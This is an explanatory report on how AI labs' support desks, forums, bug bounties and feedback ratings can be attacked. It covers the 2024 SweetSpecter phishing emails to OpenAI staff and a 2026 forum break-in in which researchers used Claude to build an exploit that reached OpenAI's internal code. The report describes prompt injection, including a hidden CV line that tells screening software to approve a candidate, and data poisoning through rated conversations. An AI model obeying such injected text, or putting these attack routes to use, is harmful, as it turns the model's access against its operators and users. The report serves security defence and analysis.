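# User support and feedback channels as attack surfaces for frontier AI developers

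## What outsiders can send to an AI lab, and what the lab must protect

Companies that train frontier AI models (labs), such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, regularly receive messages from strangers. Users ask for help, programmers report bugs, security researchers claim rewards for flaws they find, and people who chat with a model rate its answers. An inbound channel is any route by which people outside a lab send it content that staff or software will process or that will be used in training. These channels are part of the lab's attack surface, meaning all the points at which an outsider can try to enter a system or influence it. Most of what arrives is harmless, but labs hold things that criminals and governments would like to have, and the staff who read the messages may have logins that an attacker could use to get closer to them.

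### One support request

A typical request is mbabayev's post on OpenAI's public help forum, *An error occurred while processing your request*. A program built with OpenAI's agent software had stopped with an error. The error message directed the user to the help centre with a request ID, which identifies one call to OpenAI's servers, but the AI assistant there could not look the ID up. The user then asked the forum how to reach a human and offered to provide the program's execution history.

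Ordinary support work involves opening files sent by strangers. According to OpenAI's *How can I contact support?*, a user starts in a chat with a virtual assistant, and a person joins if the assistant fails. The user should then have ready an account email, the time of the fault, and any request IDs, screenshots, screen recordings and code. For interface faults, staff may also ask for a log of everything the browser exchanged with the website, which OpenAI warns can contain personal or other sensitive data.

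OpenAI tells users to leave out passwords and one-time codes. Both are credentials, which prove to a system who is asking and what they may do. Like a house key, a credential works for whoever holds it. OpenAI also asks how the user signs in, because many people use a Google, Apple or Microsoft account instead of a separate password. This is single sign-on, in which several services accept one login. If someone breaks into a user's Google account, they can also get into any other service the user opens with it, such as a music app.

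Copies of the conversation then end up in several places. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* of May 2026, the company may collect the contents of messages people send it and discloses personal data to customer service vendors, among others. For its business products, OpenAI's June 2026 list has five customer support vendors: the outsourcing firms TaskUs (working from the Philippines) and Accenture (the United States, Canada and the Philippines), and the software companies Intercom, Salesforce and Pylon Labs, the last for premium support only. They process only what the customer chooses to share in the case, but a customer with a hard-to-fix bug has good reason to share a lot.

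Some of this material goes further into the lab. OpenAI (2025) described a support operation that handles millions of requests a year and uses them to improve. Staff turn good and bad conversations into tests for the AI support agent, and recurring patterns go into the knowledge base. Support specialists also contribute data for fine-tuning, which is the further training of an existing model on chosen examples.

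The request crosses several trust boundaries on its way from the chat window to the knowledge base. A trust boundary is the point where content or a login passes from a less trusted system to a more trusted one. An office reception desk is an example, since anyone can stand outside the building, but people past the desk tend to assume that whoever they meet in the corridor belongs there.

### The channels and their readers

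Support tickets reach an AI first at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's *How to get support* describes a bot called Fin that passes harder cases to a human product support team, with messenger and email feeding one continuous conversation. Human support staff can see account records and the ticket system, and those who are employees can also reach whatever else their staff login opens. OpenAI's support agent began by answering questions and now also handles refunds, invoices and incident lookups. OpenAI (2026) said in July that its phone agent verifies callers, uses account information, takes approved actions and resolves 75% of issues without a human. OpenAI's *AI phone support* describes a more limited line, open to callers without an account, which answers general questions and cannot file a report, start an account review or connect anyone to a person. If the agent can act on accounts,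 a caller who fools it may gain access to someone else's account rather than just get a bad answer.

OpenAI also has forms for privacy requests, copyright and trademark disputes, and reports of illegal content, so legal and policy staff read submissions from strangers too.

Help forums have the widest readership. Other users answer many of the questions, as one did for mbabayev, but employees also read and moderate the forums while logged in. The lab's sign-in setup determines what else an employee's forum login can access.

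Public bug reports arrive on GitHub, where labs publish the code of some of their tools and anyone with an account can file an issue. The first reader may be a triage agent, an AI system that sorts, labels or answers incoming reports. Google's *Meet your new AI coding teammate* explains that the company automated issue triage for its Gemini CLI coding tool to keep up with a "flood" of requests, and that the agent works with the full context of the project. Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions* describes a comparable agent that can read and write the project's files, issues and pull requests (proposed changes to the code), in a workflow that uses a credential for Anthropic's service. The agent runs on a build runner, the automated machine on which a project tests and publishes its code, so it can come closer than any other reader in this inventory to the software that users install. Anthropic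 therefore lets only people with write access to the project start the agent, unless the project's owner makes an exception. This default sets a trust boundary, but a trusted maintainer can still direct the agent to a stranger's text.

A bug bounty programme pays outsiders for reporting flaws under set rules. Security engineers read the reports, which often arrive through an outside platform. OpenAI has Bugcrowd manage submissions and rewards, and Anthropic runs its programme on HackerOne. Anthropic's May 2026 rules require reproducible steps and a working proof of concept. The engineer reviewing a report therefore has to try out a stranger's demonstration of an attack, and needs access to the affected product, and perhaps its source code, to judge it.

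Red-team submissions show how to make a model misbehave, for instance by getting past its refusals. Anthropic has these sent to a different address from reports on infrastructure and code. OpenAI (2026) opened a public safety bounty in March for abuse and safety risks that don't qualify as ordinary security flaws, and its safety and security teams may pass reports between their programmes. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a bounty that gave participants early access to an unreleased safeguard and offered up to $25,000 for a method that defeated it across many topics. The people who read these submissions work on the model's defences, and the reports they keep are a collection of known weaknesses.

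A user who rates an answer with a thumbs up or down can send the lab the whole conversation along with the rating. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, which covers business products, says that the company stores the related conversation for up to five years, removes the link to the user's identity, and may use it for research and training. By default, Anthropic does not train on business customers' conversations, so a rating can make a conversation available for training when it otherwise would not be. Anthropic also stores rated conversations from consumer accounts for up to five years. Text that an outsider submits this way may be read by a researcher or used in training, where it can affect the model itself.

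### What the lab protects

Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, are the asset that security writers worry about most. A study by the American research organisation RAND (2024) singled them out because they condense the data, unpublished methods and computing power that went into training. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights gets the results without paying for the training. To run the model, the thief needs its architecture (the layout of the network), which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to produce answers. RAND put the cost of that computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words).

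Nobody can undo the theft of a model's weights. A lab can change a leaked password, but stolen weights keep working on any suitable machine, and whoever holds them can make more copies. The lab can monitor use and ban abusive users only on its own service, which the thief no longer needs. RAND observes that once a model's weights are public, guarding particular copies has no value.

Frontier model weights fill terabytes, which makes unauthorised copying a little easier to notice or block. Unreleased research is much smaller and lacks this protection. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper. It cites an estimate that such advances halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. This knowledge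 is spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and a conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to leak it. Inbound channels probably expose research more than weights, because an intruder who takes over one researcher's work account may be able to read the research well before they can reach the weights.

RAND's study names source code, training data and the integrity of the model as important, but leaves them outside its scope. Source code can reveal a lab's methods, and an attacker who can alter the code of a tool the lab distributes can reach the tool's users. Staff accounts matter because of what they give access to. User data includes conversations, payment details, and the screenshots and logs that people attach to support tickets. The integrity of training differs from the rest because an attacker can damage it without stealing anything, by making the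 model learn something the lab did not intend.

### Four routes from a channel to an asset

The published cases from 2023 to 2026 illustrate four ways of getting from a message to one of these assets.

An attacker can deceive support staff more easily because their job requires them to open messages from strangers and take their problems seriously. Spear phishing targets chosen recipients with deceptive messages meant to make them open a file, follow a link or give up access. Anthropic forbids bounty participants from trying any such deception on its employees, contractors or representatives, which keeps honest researchers from testing this route but doesn't stop attackers from using it.

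An attacker can also exploit the software that receives the content. Web forms, forum software, ticket systems and file viewers all interpret what strangers send, and a flaw in any of them can allow the content to trigger actions the recipient never approved. Training staff to be suspicious does little to prevent this, because the attack may succeed without anyone making a mistake.

Prompt injection is text placed in content that an AI reads so that the AI follows it as an instruction. The Record gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening software to approve the candidate, and the software follows the line instead of just reading it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares this with an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent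 the older attack by keeping commands and data strictly apart, but language models offer no such separation. Developers train them to favour genuine instructions, mark some passages as data and scan for suspicious text. The NCSC argues that all these measures impose a distinction on "a technology that inherently does not distinguish between the two". It prefers to think of the model as an easily confused deputy, which can end up using powers the attacker lacks on the attacker's behalf. On that view, the damage depends mainly on which powers the model has. An attack may also work only some of the time, and OpenAI's safety bounty accepts a report of a hijacked agent only if the attack works at least half the time.

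The last route is data poisoning, which means placing misleading examples in training data to change what a model learns. Attackers could do this through conversations that users rate, or through support, since OpenAI may use recordings and transcripts of calls to its AI phone line to train models. The attacker does not need to break into anything, but sees no effect until the lab trains on the material.

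### Why the channels stay open

A lab with hundreds of millions of users has to keep answering them, and in many places the law requires it. Anthropic's support page lists a contact point for EU users under the Digital Services Act, and gives British and Australian users instructions for complaints under their own online safety rules. OpenAI's privacy policy notes that users may have statutory rights to see, correct or delete their data, so they need somewhere to send those requests. Labs also need bug reports for security, because a lab that refuses them still has the bugs and hears about them later, possibly from an attacker. When Anthropic asked the public in 2024 for reports of safety problems, with enough detail to replicate them, it connected its bounty work to commitments it had made to the White House and under the G7's code of conduct for AI developers. Ratings are also useful for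 research and training because they come from real users.

Labs can narrow a support channel by limiting who can reach human staff. Anthropic gives free users only a bot, except for a few account matters, and on team plans only owners can take a case to the human team. This gives outsiders fewer chances to deceive staff, but it sends more of their messages to an AI, which is open to prompt injection.

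The remaining defences work at the boundaries. Verification means checking who sent something, or whether its claim is true, before acting on it. For example, a customer who gets a call from "the bank" can hang up and dial the number on the back of their card. Anthropic verifies the sender by checking account and payment details before it helps a locked-out subscriber with a cancellation or refund. It also requires bounty hunters to support their claims with a working proof. Neither check makes an attachment safe, since a genuine customer can send a harmful file, knowingly or not.

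Segmentation means dividing systems and identities so that a breach of one does not give access to the next. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make it the central principle for protecting unreleased research, with stricter division of information, staff and systems at each higher level of protection. They warn that it reduces productivity, because researchers work by talking to one another.

Least privilege means giving a person or program only the access its task needs. OpenAI says that each agent deployed with its customer service product receives only the knowledge and system access its job requires, and Google advises projects to approve individually each command its GitHub agent may run. Convenience can lead to broader access. Anthropic's standard GitHub app uses one set of permissions for several features, so projects that install it must accept some permissions that the coding agent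 never uses. To grant only what the agent needs, a project must create its own app.

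## Malware sent to OpenAI staff as ChatGPT support requests, 2024

In May 2024 someone claiming to be a ChatGPT user emailed a small number of OpenAI employees, asking for help with a problem and attaching a file that contained malware. *SweetSpecter* (2024), OpenAI's case study of the attempt, attributes it to a suspected China-based group of the same name. The group emerged in 2023, and earlier reports described it attacking political bodies in the Middle East, Africa and Asia. As far as OpenAI knew, nobody had publicly identified an American AI company as one of the group's targets before.

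Anyone who opened the attachment would have given the group control of their computer. The group could then have run commands, taken screenshots and copied data. Proofpoint, an email security company, examined the same malware, and its *Security Brief* (2024) adds that the malware could record keystrokes, including any passwords the employee typed.

An unnamed "credible source" outside OpenAI reported that its security team had seen SweetSpecter emailing OpenAI employees at their work and personal addresses. OpenAI's security staff contacted the employees they believed were targets and found that existing controls had kept the emails out of their work inboxes. They also traced the infrastructure behind the campaign to a cluster of ChatGPT accounts, which OpenAI banned. The account holders had asked about software flaws, sought help with code, and requested variations on a job recruitment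 message. OpenAI judged that they could have found everything the models gave them in public sources.

### Who received the emails

Proofpoint published its findings on 16 May 2024, almost five months before OpenAI commented publicly. It counted fewer than ten recipients, all of whom appeared from public information to be directly connected to a single leading American AI organisation, which Proofpoint did not name. The organisation was almost certainly OpenAI, whose later account reproduces one of the emails and credits Proofpoint. That credit also makes Proofpoint a likely candidate for the unnamed source of the tip, though neither company says so in its account. Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024) noted that phishing campaigns are rarely this precise and limited.

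The count covers what Proofpoint's own monitoring detected, so it is best read as a minimum. OpenAI says only "a small number". Neither company lists the recipients' jobs, but Proofpoint calls them AI experts and says the sender showed interest in reaching "technical personnel" and in a specific piece of software. Almost all the addresses in the group's known campaigns appeared to be publicly available, so the group probably needed no inside help to find its targets.

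The evidence about who sent the emails is thinner. Cisco's security research arm, Talos, had suspected Chinese speakers after studying earlier attacks with the same malware. It found Chinese names in the metadata of the attackers' documents. It also noted that Chinese groups had long favoured a related family of malware, and that an attack on Uzbekistan's foreign ministry fitted the known interests of Chinese intelligence. Proofpoint confirmed the language traces but had no further evidence for the attribution, and could not link the campaign to a specific state objective with high confidence. It thought the attackers were probably seeking non-public information about generative AI. The emails coincided with a news report that the US government was working to limit Chinese access to the technology.

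Fiegerman (2024), in *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees*, adds that China's government has repeatedly denied American allegations that organisations in the country carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI bases its attribution on an assessment by a source it does not name. The public evidence therefore supports the claim that the attackers spoke Chinese more strongly than the claim that they worked on a government's orders, though a careful attacker can plant language traces to mislead investigators.

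### Work inboxes and personal inboxes

OpenAI's claim about the work inboxes is specific, and it is plausible because security companies had known this malware since November 2023, Proofpoint did not consider the group's methods technically sophisticated, and email filters are designed to catch such attachments. The trust boundary was between the public email system and OpenAI's own, and OpenAI says it stopped the emails there, before any employee had to judge whether the request was genuine. Proofpoint did not report whether the emails got through, so the claim rests on OpenAI's word.

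A filter can also block a malicious attachment without anyone noticing that a foreign group is targeting a handful of researchers. OpenAI begins its account of the investigation with the outside tip and credits industry partners with a key role in identifying the attempts. It does not say there whether its own staff had already spotted the pattern among the blocked messages.

The outcome of the emails sent to personal addresses is harder to assess. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024), the longer report in which the case study first appeared, calls the phishing of both personal and corporate addresses unsuccessful, but its detailed finding covers only corporate email. A later passage says that OpenAI's security mechanisms blocked the emails "before they reached employee inboxes", without specifying corporate inboxes. It probably also means only work inboxes, because a company's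 filters do not normally screen its employees' private email.

The published account shows that the group wrote to personal addresses and that OpenAI considers those attempts failures, but not whether the emails arrived, whether anyone opened the attachment, or how OpenAI ruled that out. The security team may have asked the employees, but their answers would be fairly weak evidence because the malware ran in the background and a victim might have noticed nothing. An inspection of their home computers would be much stronger evidence, but OpenAI does not mention one. The employees' private email providers may also have stopped the messages. Proofpoint thanks a security team at Yahoo, which runs a large personal email service, for its help with the investigation, but does not say what the team contributed.

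If an employee signs in to work from a personal computer, malware on that machine could record the password or misuse an open session, and single sign-on would give the intruder access to more systems. How far an intruder could have got this way depends on whether OpenAI accepted staff logins from personal computers in 2024, which its account does not discuss. Malware sent to employees' personal email poses much less risk to a lab that accepts logins only from machines it manages.

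### Why a plea for help works

If an email had got through, its success would have depended on whether its cover story was believable. A company with a mass product routinely gets requests for help from strangers. The group wrote from a free email account, as a genuine user might. Attachments are also normal, since OpenAI's support staff ask users for screenshots and logs. Checking whether the sender had a ChatGPT account might not have exposed the group either, because it had several.

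Genuine users also have reasons to bypass the official channel. For example, mbabayev got no useful help from the help centre's AI assistant. A user in that position might well look up an employee's address and write to them directly. Most people who work on a product want it to work, and an employee who refuses to help may be turning away a frustrated customer.

*US AI Experts Targeted in SugarGh0st RAT Campaign* (Dark Reading, 2024) reports that the sender asked the recipient either to help with some questions about the fault or to forward them to the relevant technical staff. This was a small request, and a recipient who could not answer the questions could still easily help by forwarding them. Forwarding would also have moved the message across a trust boundary, because the next reader would have received it from a colleague instead of a stranger.

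Poor English has never been strong evidence that a support request is an attack, because many genuine ChatGPT users write in a second language. Attackers also now make fewer mistakes. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes phishing operators with apparent links to China who used ChatGPT to write fluent emails adapted to the recipients' languages.

OpenAI has not explained why the group wrote to chosen employees instead of the support desk, but access is probably a large part of the reason. A researcher's computer gives much more access to unreleased work than a support agent's. Support staff also expect files from strangers every day and can prepare for them, whereas a researcher who rarely receives one may have no procedure to follow.

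The attacker's choice of target had a weakness. A support request looks out of place in a researcher's inbox, and the researcher can refer the user to the help centre without opening anything. Staff can easily be taught to do this, and it causes genuine users little inconvenience, but the help centre then needs a safe way to handle the attachment.

Staff messages can be valuable to an intruder who reaches no other systems. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes an intrusion into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023. The hacker took details about the design of OpenAI's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work, but did not reach the systems where the company builds and keeps its models. OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual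 and knew of no ties to a foreign government. Neither this report nor Morris (2024), in *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases*, explains how the hacker got in, and OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed it. The intrusion is therefore evidence of what staff discussions contain, but not of phishing or a support channel failure.

Attackers more commonly pose as an AI company writing to its users than as users writing to the company. In 2026 Microsoft reported a campaign of fake ChatGPT payment notices that reached as many as 100,000 emails in one day. Another campaign, in April, sent fake notices about violations of Claude's usage rules to people at more than 2,000 organisations. Microsoft stresses that the attackers used the companies' brands but had not broken into the companies. A user who receives a suspicious notice has good reason to send it to the real company and ask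 whether it is genuine, so an honest support request may arrive with a malicious file attached.

### Espionage against labs in 2025 and 2026

The espionage cases that have drawn the most attention since then involve insiders and personal contacts, and none began with a support request. In October 2026 the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer whom they accuse of planting a listening device in a company conference room. Ma (2026) reports in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* that the Justice Department alleged he was in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. In *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem*, DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) cite researchers who saw the case as a reason for tighter limits on what employees can access. In November the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia lost his job after admitting to an affair with a woman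 whom US officials suspect of passing information to China. Nvidia's board does not think she obtained company secrets.

In a filing with the American securities regulator before its stock market listing in November 2026, Anthropic said that people using false identities had applied for jobs there and that it expected more to try. It also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on employees after they join. As with support requests, the company has to read job applications from strangers if it wants to recruit anyone, but a false applicant who is hired also receives a staff login.

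The labs have responded by hiring people who used to do counterintelligence for governments. Anthropic hired nine people for such work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to mid-November, according to figures from the workforce data company Revelio Labs cited by Ma. OpenAI's total rose from nine in 2025 to 22 in 2026. Most of the salaries are between $200,000 and $500,000.

*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and that Anthropic has hired people from American intelligence to look for risks among its own employees. The newspaper relied on a person familiar with each company's plans. Some senior appointments are public. OpenAI put Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, on its board in 2024, and in August 2025 it made Aristedes Mahairas, who had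 spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its head of corporate security. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA. OpenAI has also walled off parts of its offices and put public and private meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules.

Much of this effort goes into watching employees and visitors, which would have done little against the 2024 emails. A threat intelligence job at Anthropic is more relevant. According to Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), a Chinese report on the recruitment drive, the company wants an engineer to track groups that target AI labs and to analyse malware and phishing sites. The engineer might connect a few blocked emails to a known group before an outsider alerts the company. OpenAI's advertisement for a senior investigator covers threats from employees, outside attackers and suppliers.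 It asks for at least eight years' experience, while a similar but more junior post in 2024 required three.

The labs cannot solve the problem by hiring only Americans. Federal and Californian law bars OpenAI from refusing to hire people because of their nationality, according to The Star, and policy researchers have argued that excluding foreign talent could seriously slow American AI work. An article on the legal site Just Security recommends a practice used by companies that handle export-controlled technology, which control what foreign employees can access under a written plan and vet people according to the risk. The US administration has promised to help private companies with the vetting.

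OpenAI has also changed its technical defences, although mainly in response to AI-driven attacks. Brockman, OpenAI's president, writes in *The Defender's Window* (2026) that AI now examines almost all of the company's initial security alerts before a person does. He also says that OpenAI designs its systems so that a catastrophe would require several independent controls to fail at once. The public account of the SweetSpecter emails documents one such control, the corporate email filter, which messages to personal addresses did not have to pass through.

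## OpenAI's help forum and the takeover of staff accounts, 2026

In July 2026 three security researchers used OpenAI's public help forum to reach the company's internal code in under 72 hours, without having to deceive anyone. They took control of the forum through a flaw in how it handled images. A flaw in OpenAI's login system then let them take over the ChatGPT accounts of several employees who had signed in to the forum. At least one of those employees had connected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to the company's private code on GitHub.

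Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini, who did the research, work for Hacktron, a small security firm in India, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. *Hacking OpenAI*, which they wrote under their online names (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026), gives the fullest account. The Hacker News (2026) stresses that this was research and not a hostile attack. The team reported the flaws, proved its access with a harmless change and stopped.

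OpenAI has said little in public. *Дослідники використали Claude з Anthropic для злому OpenAI* (Сизов, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it has fixed the problems, and Hacktron's timeline includes an OpenAI comment on the reward. Discourse, which makes the forum's software, published a security advisory. Most of the detail therefore depends on the account of Hacktron, which sells security tools and services and benefits from the publicity. But OpenAI paid for the finding and asked Hacktron to remove the link to the proposed code change, a request it is unlikely to have made if the change did not exist.

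### Which system trusted which

eSecurity Planet's *Malicious HEIF Upload Reached OpenAI’s Internal GitHub, Researchers Reveal* (2026) traces the route from the forum through OpenAI's identity layer to a connected Codex account, and from there to the code repository. Each system on this route accepted something from the one before it.

The forum accepted images from its members, since a screenshot is often the quickest way to explain a fault. It passed some of these images to a widely used image-decoding library (a ready-made component that turns an image file into a picture) and relied on the library to handle files from strangers safely. Members could sign in with their OpenAI accounts, so the forum used the same login system that ChatGPT and Codex relied on to identify users. GitHub accepted requests from Codex because an employee had authorised the agent to work on the company's code.

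All of these arrangements have an ordinary purpose. A coding agent needs to see the code to be of much use, and a forum gets more questions if people don't need a separate password. Together, these arrangements meant that an image from a stranger could lead to a request inside OpenAI's repository that appeared to come from a member of staff.

This attack only required an employee to sign in to the company's own help forum, a normal part of moderating it or answering a question, whereas the SweetSpecter emails sent to employees in 2024 required them to open an attachment. Training in how to spot suspicious messages would have made no difference to the forum attack.

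### The events of 25 July

Hacktron had begun looking for flaws at frontier AI companies a few months earlier. The team suspected that breaking into the forum might give access to other OpenAI services because of the shared login, and looked for a way in to test the idea. It started with the forum's image handling on Thursday 23 July.

| Date and time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 July, 05:00–06:00 | The team gains administrator control of the forum |
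| 25 July, 08:00–10:00 | It confirms that the problem affects other OpenAI products and files a report through OpenAI's bug bounty programme |
| 25 July, 13:30–15:30 | It enters employees' accounts, proposes a harmless change in the internal repository, adds this to its report and stops |
| 25 July, 22:49 | OpenAI replies that it has fixed the issue on its side |
| 26–28 July | Discourse replies, prepares a fix and publishes its advisory |
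| 1 September | OpenAI pays $6,500 and marks the report as resolved |

The first report reached OpenAI's bounty programme hours before the researchers entered the repository. They kept testing to show how serious the problem was. They also contacted friends at OpenAI over X, perhaps because they did not want to rely on a submission queue at the weekend. OpenAI confirmed its fix about 14 hours after the first report and a little over seven hours after the team stopped. Trent (2026) harshly criticises OpenAI's security in *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did* but credits the company with a fast response.

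To prove they had access without learning anything sensitive, the researchers used an employee's Codex account to open a pull request, a proposed change that has no effect until someone accepts it. Trent adds that the request concerned a README, a file that introduces a project. It was number 1,186,742, which gives some idea of how busy the repository is, but GitHub numbers pull requests and problem reports in a single sequence, so this is not a count of the changes OpenAI has made.

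Reports differ on how many employees were affected. *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (Bradbury, 2026) mentions one employee's account, while rootxharsh and colleagues say they compromised several. Both can be true if the team took over several ChatGPT accounts but used only one person's Codex connection for the proof.

OpenAI paid the $6,500 for the flaw in its login system, so the award covered less than many headlines suggested. Сизов describes the operation as part of OpenAI's bounty programme, but OpenAI says it had explicitly excluded testing of the forum, which Discourse hosts, and that the award "recognizes the OpenAI-side finding, not the actions against Discourse". The researchers broke into the forum without the programme's permission. Trent considers the sum tiny compared with what a thief might have got for the code, though that is a complaint about bounty pricing in general.

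Hacktron's timeline contains no sign that OpenAI or Discourse noticed the intrusion before the team reported it. The researchers then tested image handling at other companies. According to Trent, they say only Shopify noticed, even though their tests had been crashing image-processing software. If that is right, few of these companies were monitoring their image handling closely. A hostile intruder would have had more time than the researchers did, because OpenAI started its repair only after they reported the intrusion.

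### The flaw in the forum software

The forum flaw originated in the image library, not at OpenAI. The library's developers had changed the faulty code in 2025 without recording that the change was related to security. Cornelißen (2026), in *Von der Backport-Lücke zum OpenAI-Konto*, checked Hacktron's report against the official advisories and found that a public notice of the flaw, with a fix, had appeared on 19 May 2026. In July, the operating system that Discourse's software ran on still came with the faulty version.

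The break-in came sixty-seven days after the public notice of a dangerous flaw in the library. The library's developers had already fixed the flaw, but the people who package the operating system had not yet passed the fix on, so a forum operator who installed every available update might still have been running the vulnerable version. Discourse had built on that package, and the security of OpenAI's employee logins depended on Discourse. Trent argues that nobody along this chain treated the image decoder as a security boundary, and the dates support this.

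The flaw's severity was 7.1 out of 10 in its public record, but Discourse rated it 8.8, according to Trent, probably because its software passed strangers' images straight to the library. Hacktron's *HEIF Heist*, a report on the wider campaign, lists Slack, Meta and GitHub's product for businesses among those where the firm found ways to attack the handling of images. OpenAI keeps its code on GitHub, though nothing suggests that this flaw played any part in how the team reached it.

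Discourse had a fix ready on Monday 27 July, two days after the report. It also moved image processing into a sandbox, a closed-off environment meant to contain the damage if a file takes over the program that opens it. Discourse patched the forums it hosts. Organisations that run the software themselves had to rebuild their installations, because the usual update from the web interface might leave the old library in place.

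The forum flaw alone would have made for an embarrassing breach. An intruder with administrator control could read what the forum stores, which normally includes private messages and members' email addresses. They could also post harmful instructions under an employee's name, and users might follow them because they seemed to come from OpenAI. But a help forum doesn't need to store ChatGPT conversations or company code, and Discourse was hosting this one, so the intruder would have needed another way into OpenAI's own systems.

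### The flaw in OpenAI's login

The staff accounts were taken over through single sign-on. When people sign in to a website with their OpenAI account, the website should receive only confirmation of who they are, not the ability to use that account. Their OpenAI accounts should therefore stay safe even if an attacker takes over the website.

OpenAI's system also let someone who controlled the forum turn a member's forum login into access to the same person's ChatGPT and Codex accounts. rootxharsh and colleagues call this a misconfiguration, and OpenAI accepted in its comment on the award that the finding was on its own side. Trent reports that Hacktron thinks Discourse had nothing to do with this second step. Any other website that used the same login would have given an intruder the same access, whether OpenAI or an outside company ran it.

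The repairs support this separation. OpenAI confirmed its fix on Saturday evening, and Discourse did not have one until Monday. In between, the forum software was still vulnerable, but according to OpenAI, a break-in there no longer gave access to anyone's ChatGPT account. If Discourse had patched the image handling and OpenAI had left its login unchanged, the next flaw in any connected website could have exposed ChatGPT accounts again.

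According to Hacktron, anyone who logged in to the forum, not only staff, could have lost control of their ChatGPT and Codex accounts. A user like mbabayev, who turned to the forum because the help centre had failed, would have put their private conversations at risk by logging in to ask a question. The team does not report entering any ordinary user's account.

The consequences were worse for employees because OpenAI's staff use the same products as its customers, and an employee's stolen account may come with an agent that can work on the company's own code. The login system for a mass-market product had become one way into the internal repository, and the public forum was connected to that system. Other labs whose staff build software with their own coding agents could easily end up with the same arrangement.

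The table compares what an intruder who controlled the forum could reach under the July 2026 design with what they could have reached if forum identities had worked only there. The right-hand column is an inference from the published accounts, since nobody tested it.

| Target | With the shared login | With separate forum identities |
|---|---|---|
| Forum messages, member records and settings | Yes | Yes |
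| ChatGPT and Codex accounts of people who had signed in to the forum | Yes, shown on several employees' accounts | No |
| OpenAI's internal code repository | Yes, through an employee's connected Codex account | No |
| Employees' Slack, email and other connected services | Possibly, where the employee had connected them; not tested | No |
| Model weights | No access reported | No route from the forum |

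Even with separate identities, an intruder could have tried to deceive employees who visited the forum, and an employee who used the same password for both accounts would have undone much of the separation. Unlike an attack through the shared login, however, these methods require someone to make a mistake.

### How far the access went

Nobody has reported that the researchers reached model weights, and their proof does not show whether they could have. A lab would not normally keep a frontier model's weights in a code repository. To reach them, the team would have had to cross further boundaries, which it did not try to do. OpenAI has not published a description of those boundaries.

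The repository was a monorepo, a single store for many projects. An intruder who could read it might learn research methods, or study how OpenAI's other systems work before attacking them. Hacktron says its discovery could have allowed someone to copy OpenAI's private repositories. The researchers did not do so, and the public record does not show how much of the code the employee's account could open.

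The pull request also does not show that an intruder could have altered OpenAI's products, because a person or an automatic check would normally have to approve a change before it took effect. Trent describes the result as a demonstrated way to write to the repository, which is fair as long as "write" means proposing a change. A hostile proposal that seemed to come from a trusted colleague would have been more likely to be approved than one from a stranger, but how much more likely depends on how carefully OpenAI reviews its own staff's work.

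Any other services that employees had linked to their accounts might have been as valuable as the code. rootxharsh and colleagues say people can link services such as Slack and email to ChatGPT and Codex, and they describe the possible reach as "huge" but theoretical. The 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's internal messaging had already shown how much staff discussions can reveal.

### What Claude did, and what it cost

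The researchers used models from Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. They began with Claude Opus 4.8, which found that the image library lacked certain security fixes. The model then wrote an exploit, a way of using the flaw to take control, that worked in simplified test conditions. Over several sessions, it could not make the exploit work reliably against Discourse's normal setup.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on the evening of 24 July. The team gave it the same problem in a new session, and by Trent's account it produced a working exploit in about three hours. The exploit was for a different type of processor from the one Discourse uses, so it still needed adapting. By the next morning the researchers could take over a copy of the forum software on their own machines, and soon afterwards the real forum. Anthropic had announced large gains over Opus 4.8, especially in agentic coding, and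 the researchers' experience fits that.

The researchers also did much of the work. They chose OpenAI as a target, guessed that the forum's login might give access to more than the forum, decided to look at image handling, and built the test setup. Trent also credits them, not the model, with finding the flaw in the login system. They decided how to use the access they gained, including what to leave unread. The Hacker News writes that the researchers used Opus 5 to chain the two flaws together, which gives the model a larger role than Trent's more detailed account supports.

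Trent says the AI tokens for Hacktron's whole campaign against image handling at many companies cost under $3,000, so the share for OpenAI must have been smaller. The figure leaves out wages, which were probably the larger expense, since Hacktron names four people who worked on the campaign and says it lasted several months.

Hacktron's *Security research & insights* describes an earlier project in which one of the firm's researchers had an older Claude Opus write an exploit for an outdated copy of the Chrome browser inside the chat program Discord. It took a week, $2,283 in fees and about 20 hours of human help whenever the model got stuck. As a rough comparison, that single exploit cost almost as much as the entire later campaign. Browsers are hard targets, so some of the difference comes from the task rather than from better models.

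In its wider campaign, Hacktron used OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol as well as Opus 5. It says that with such a model, it took roughly one to three days to go from first looking at a service to controlling it. It also warns that each target needs its own preparation.

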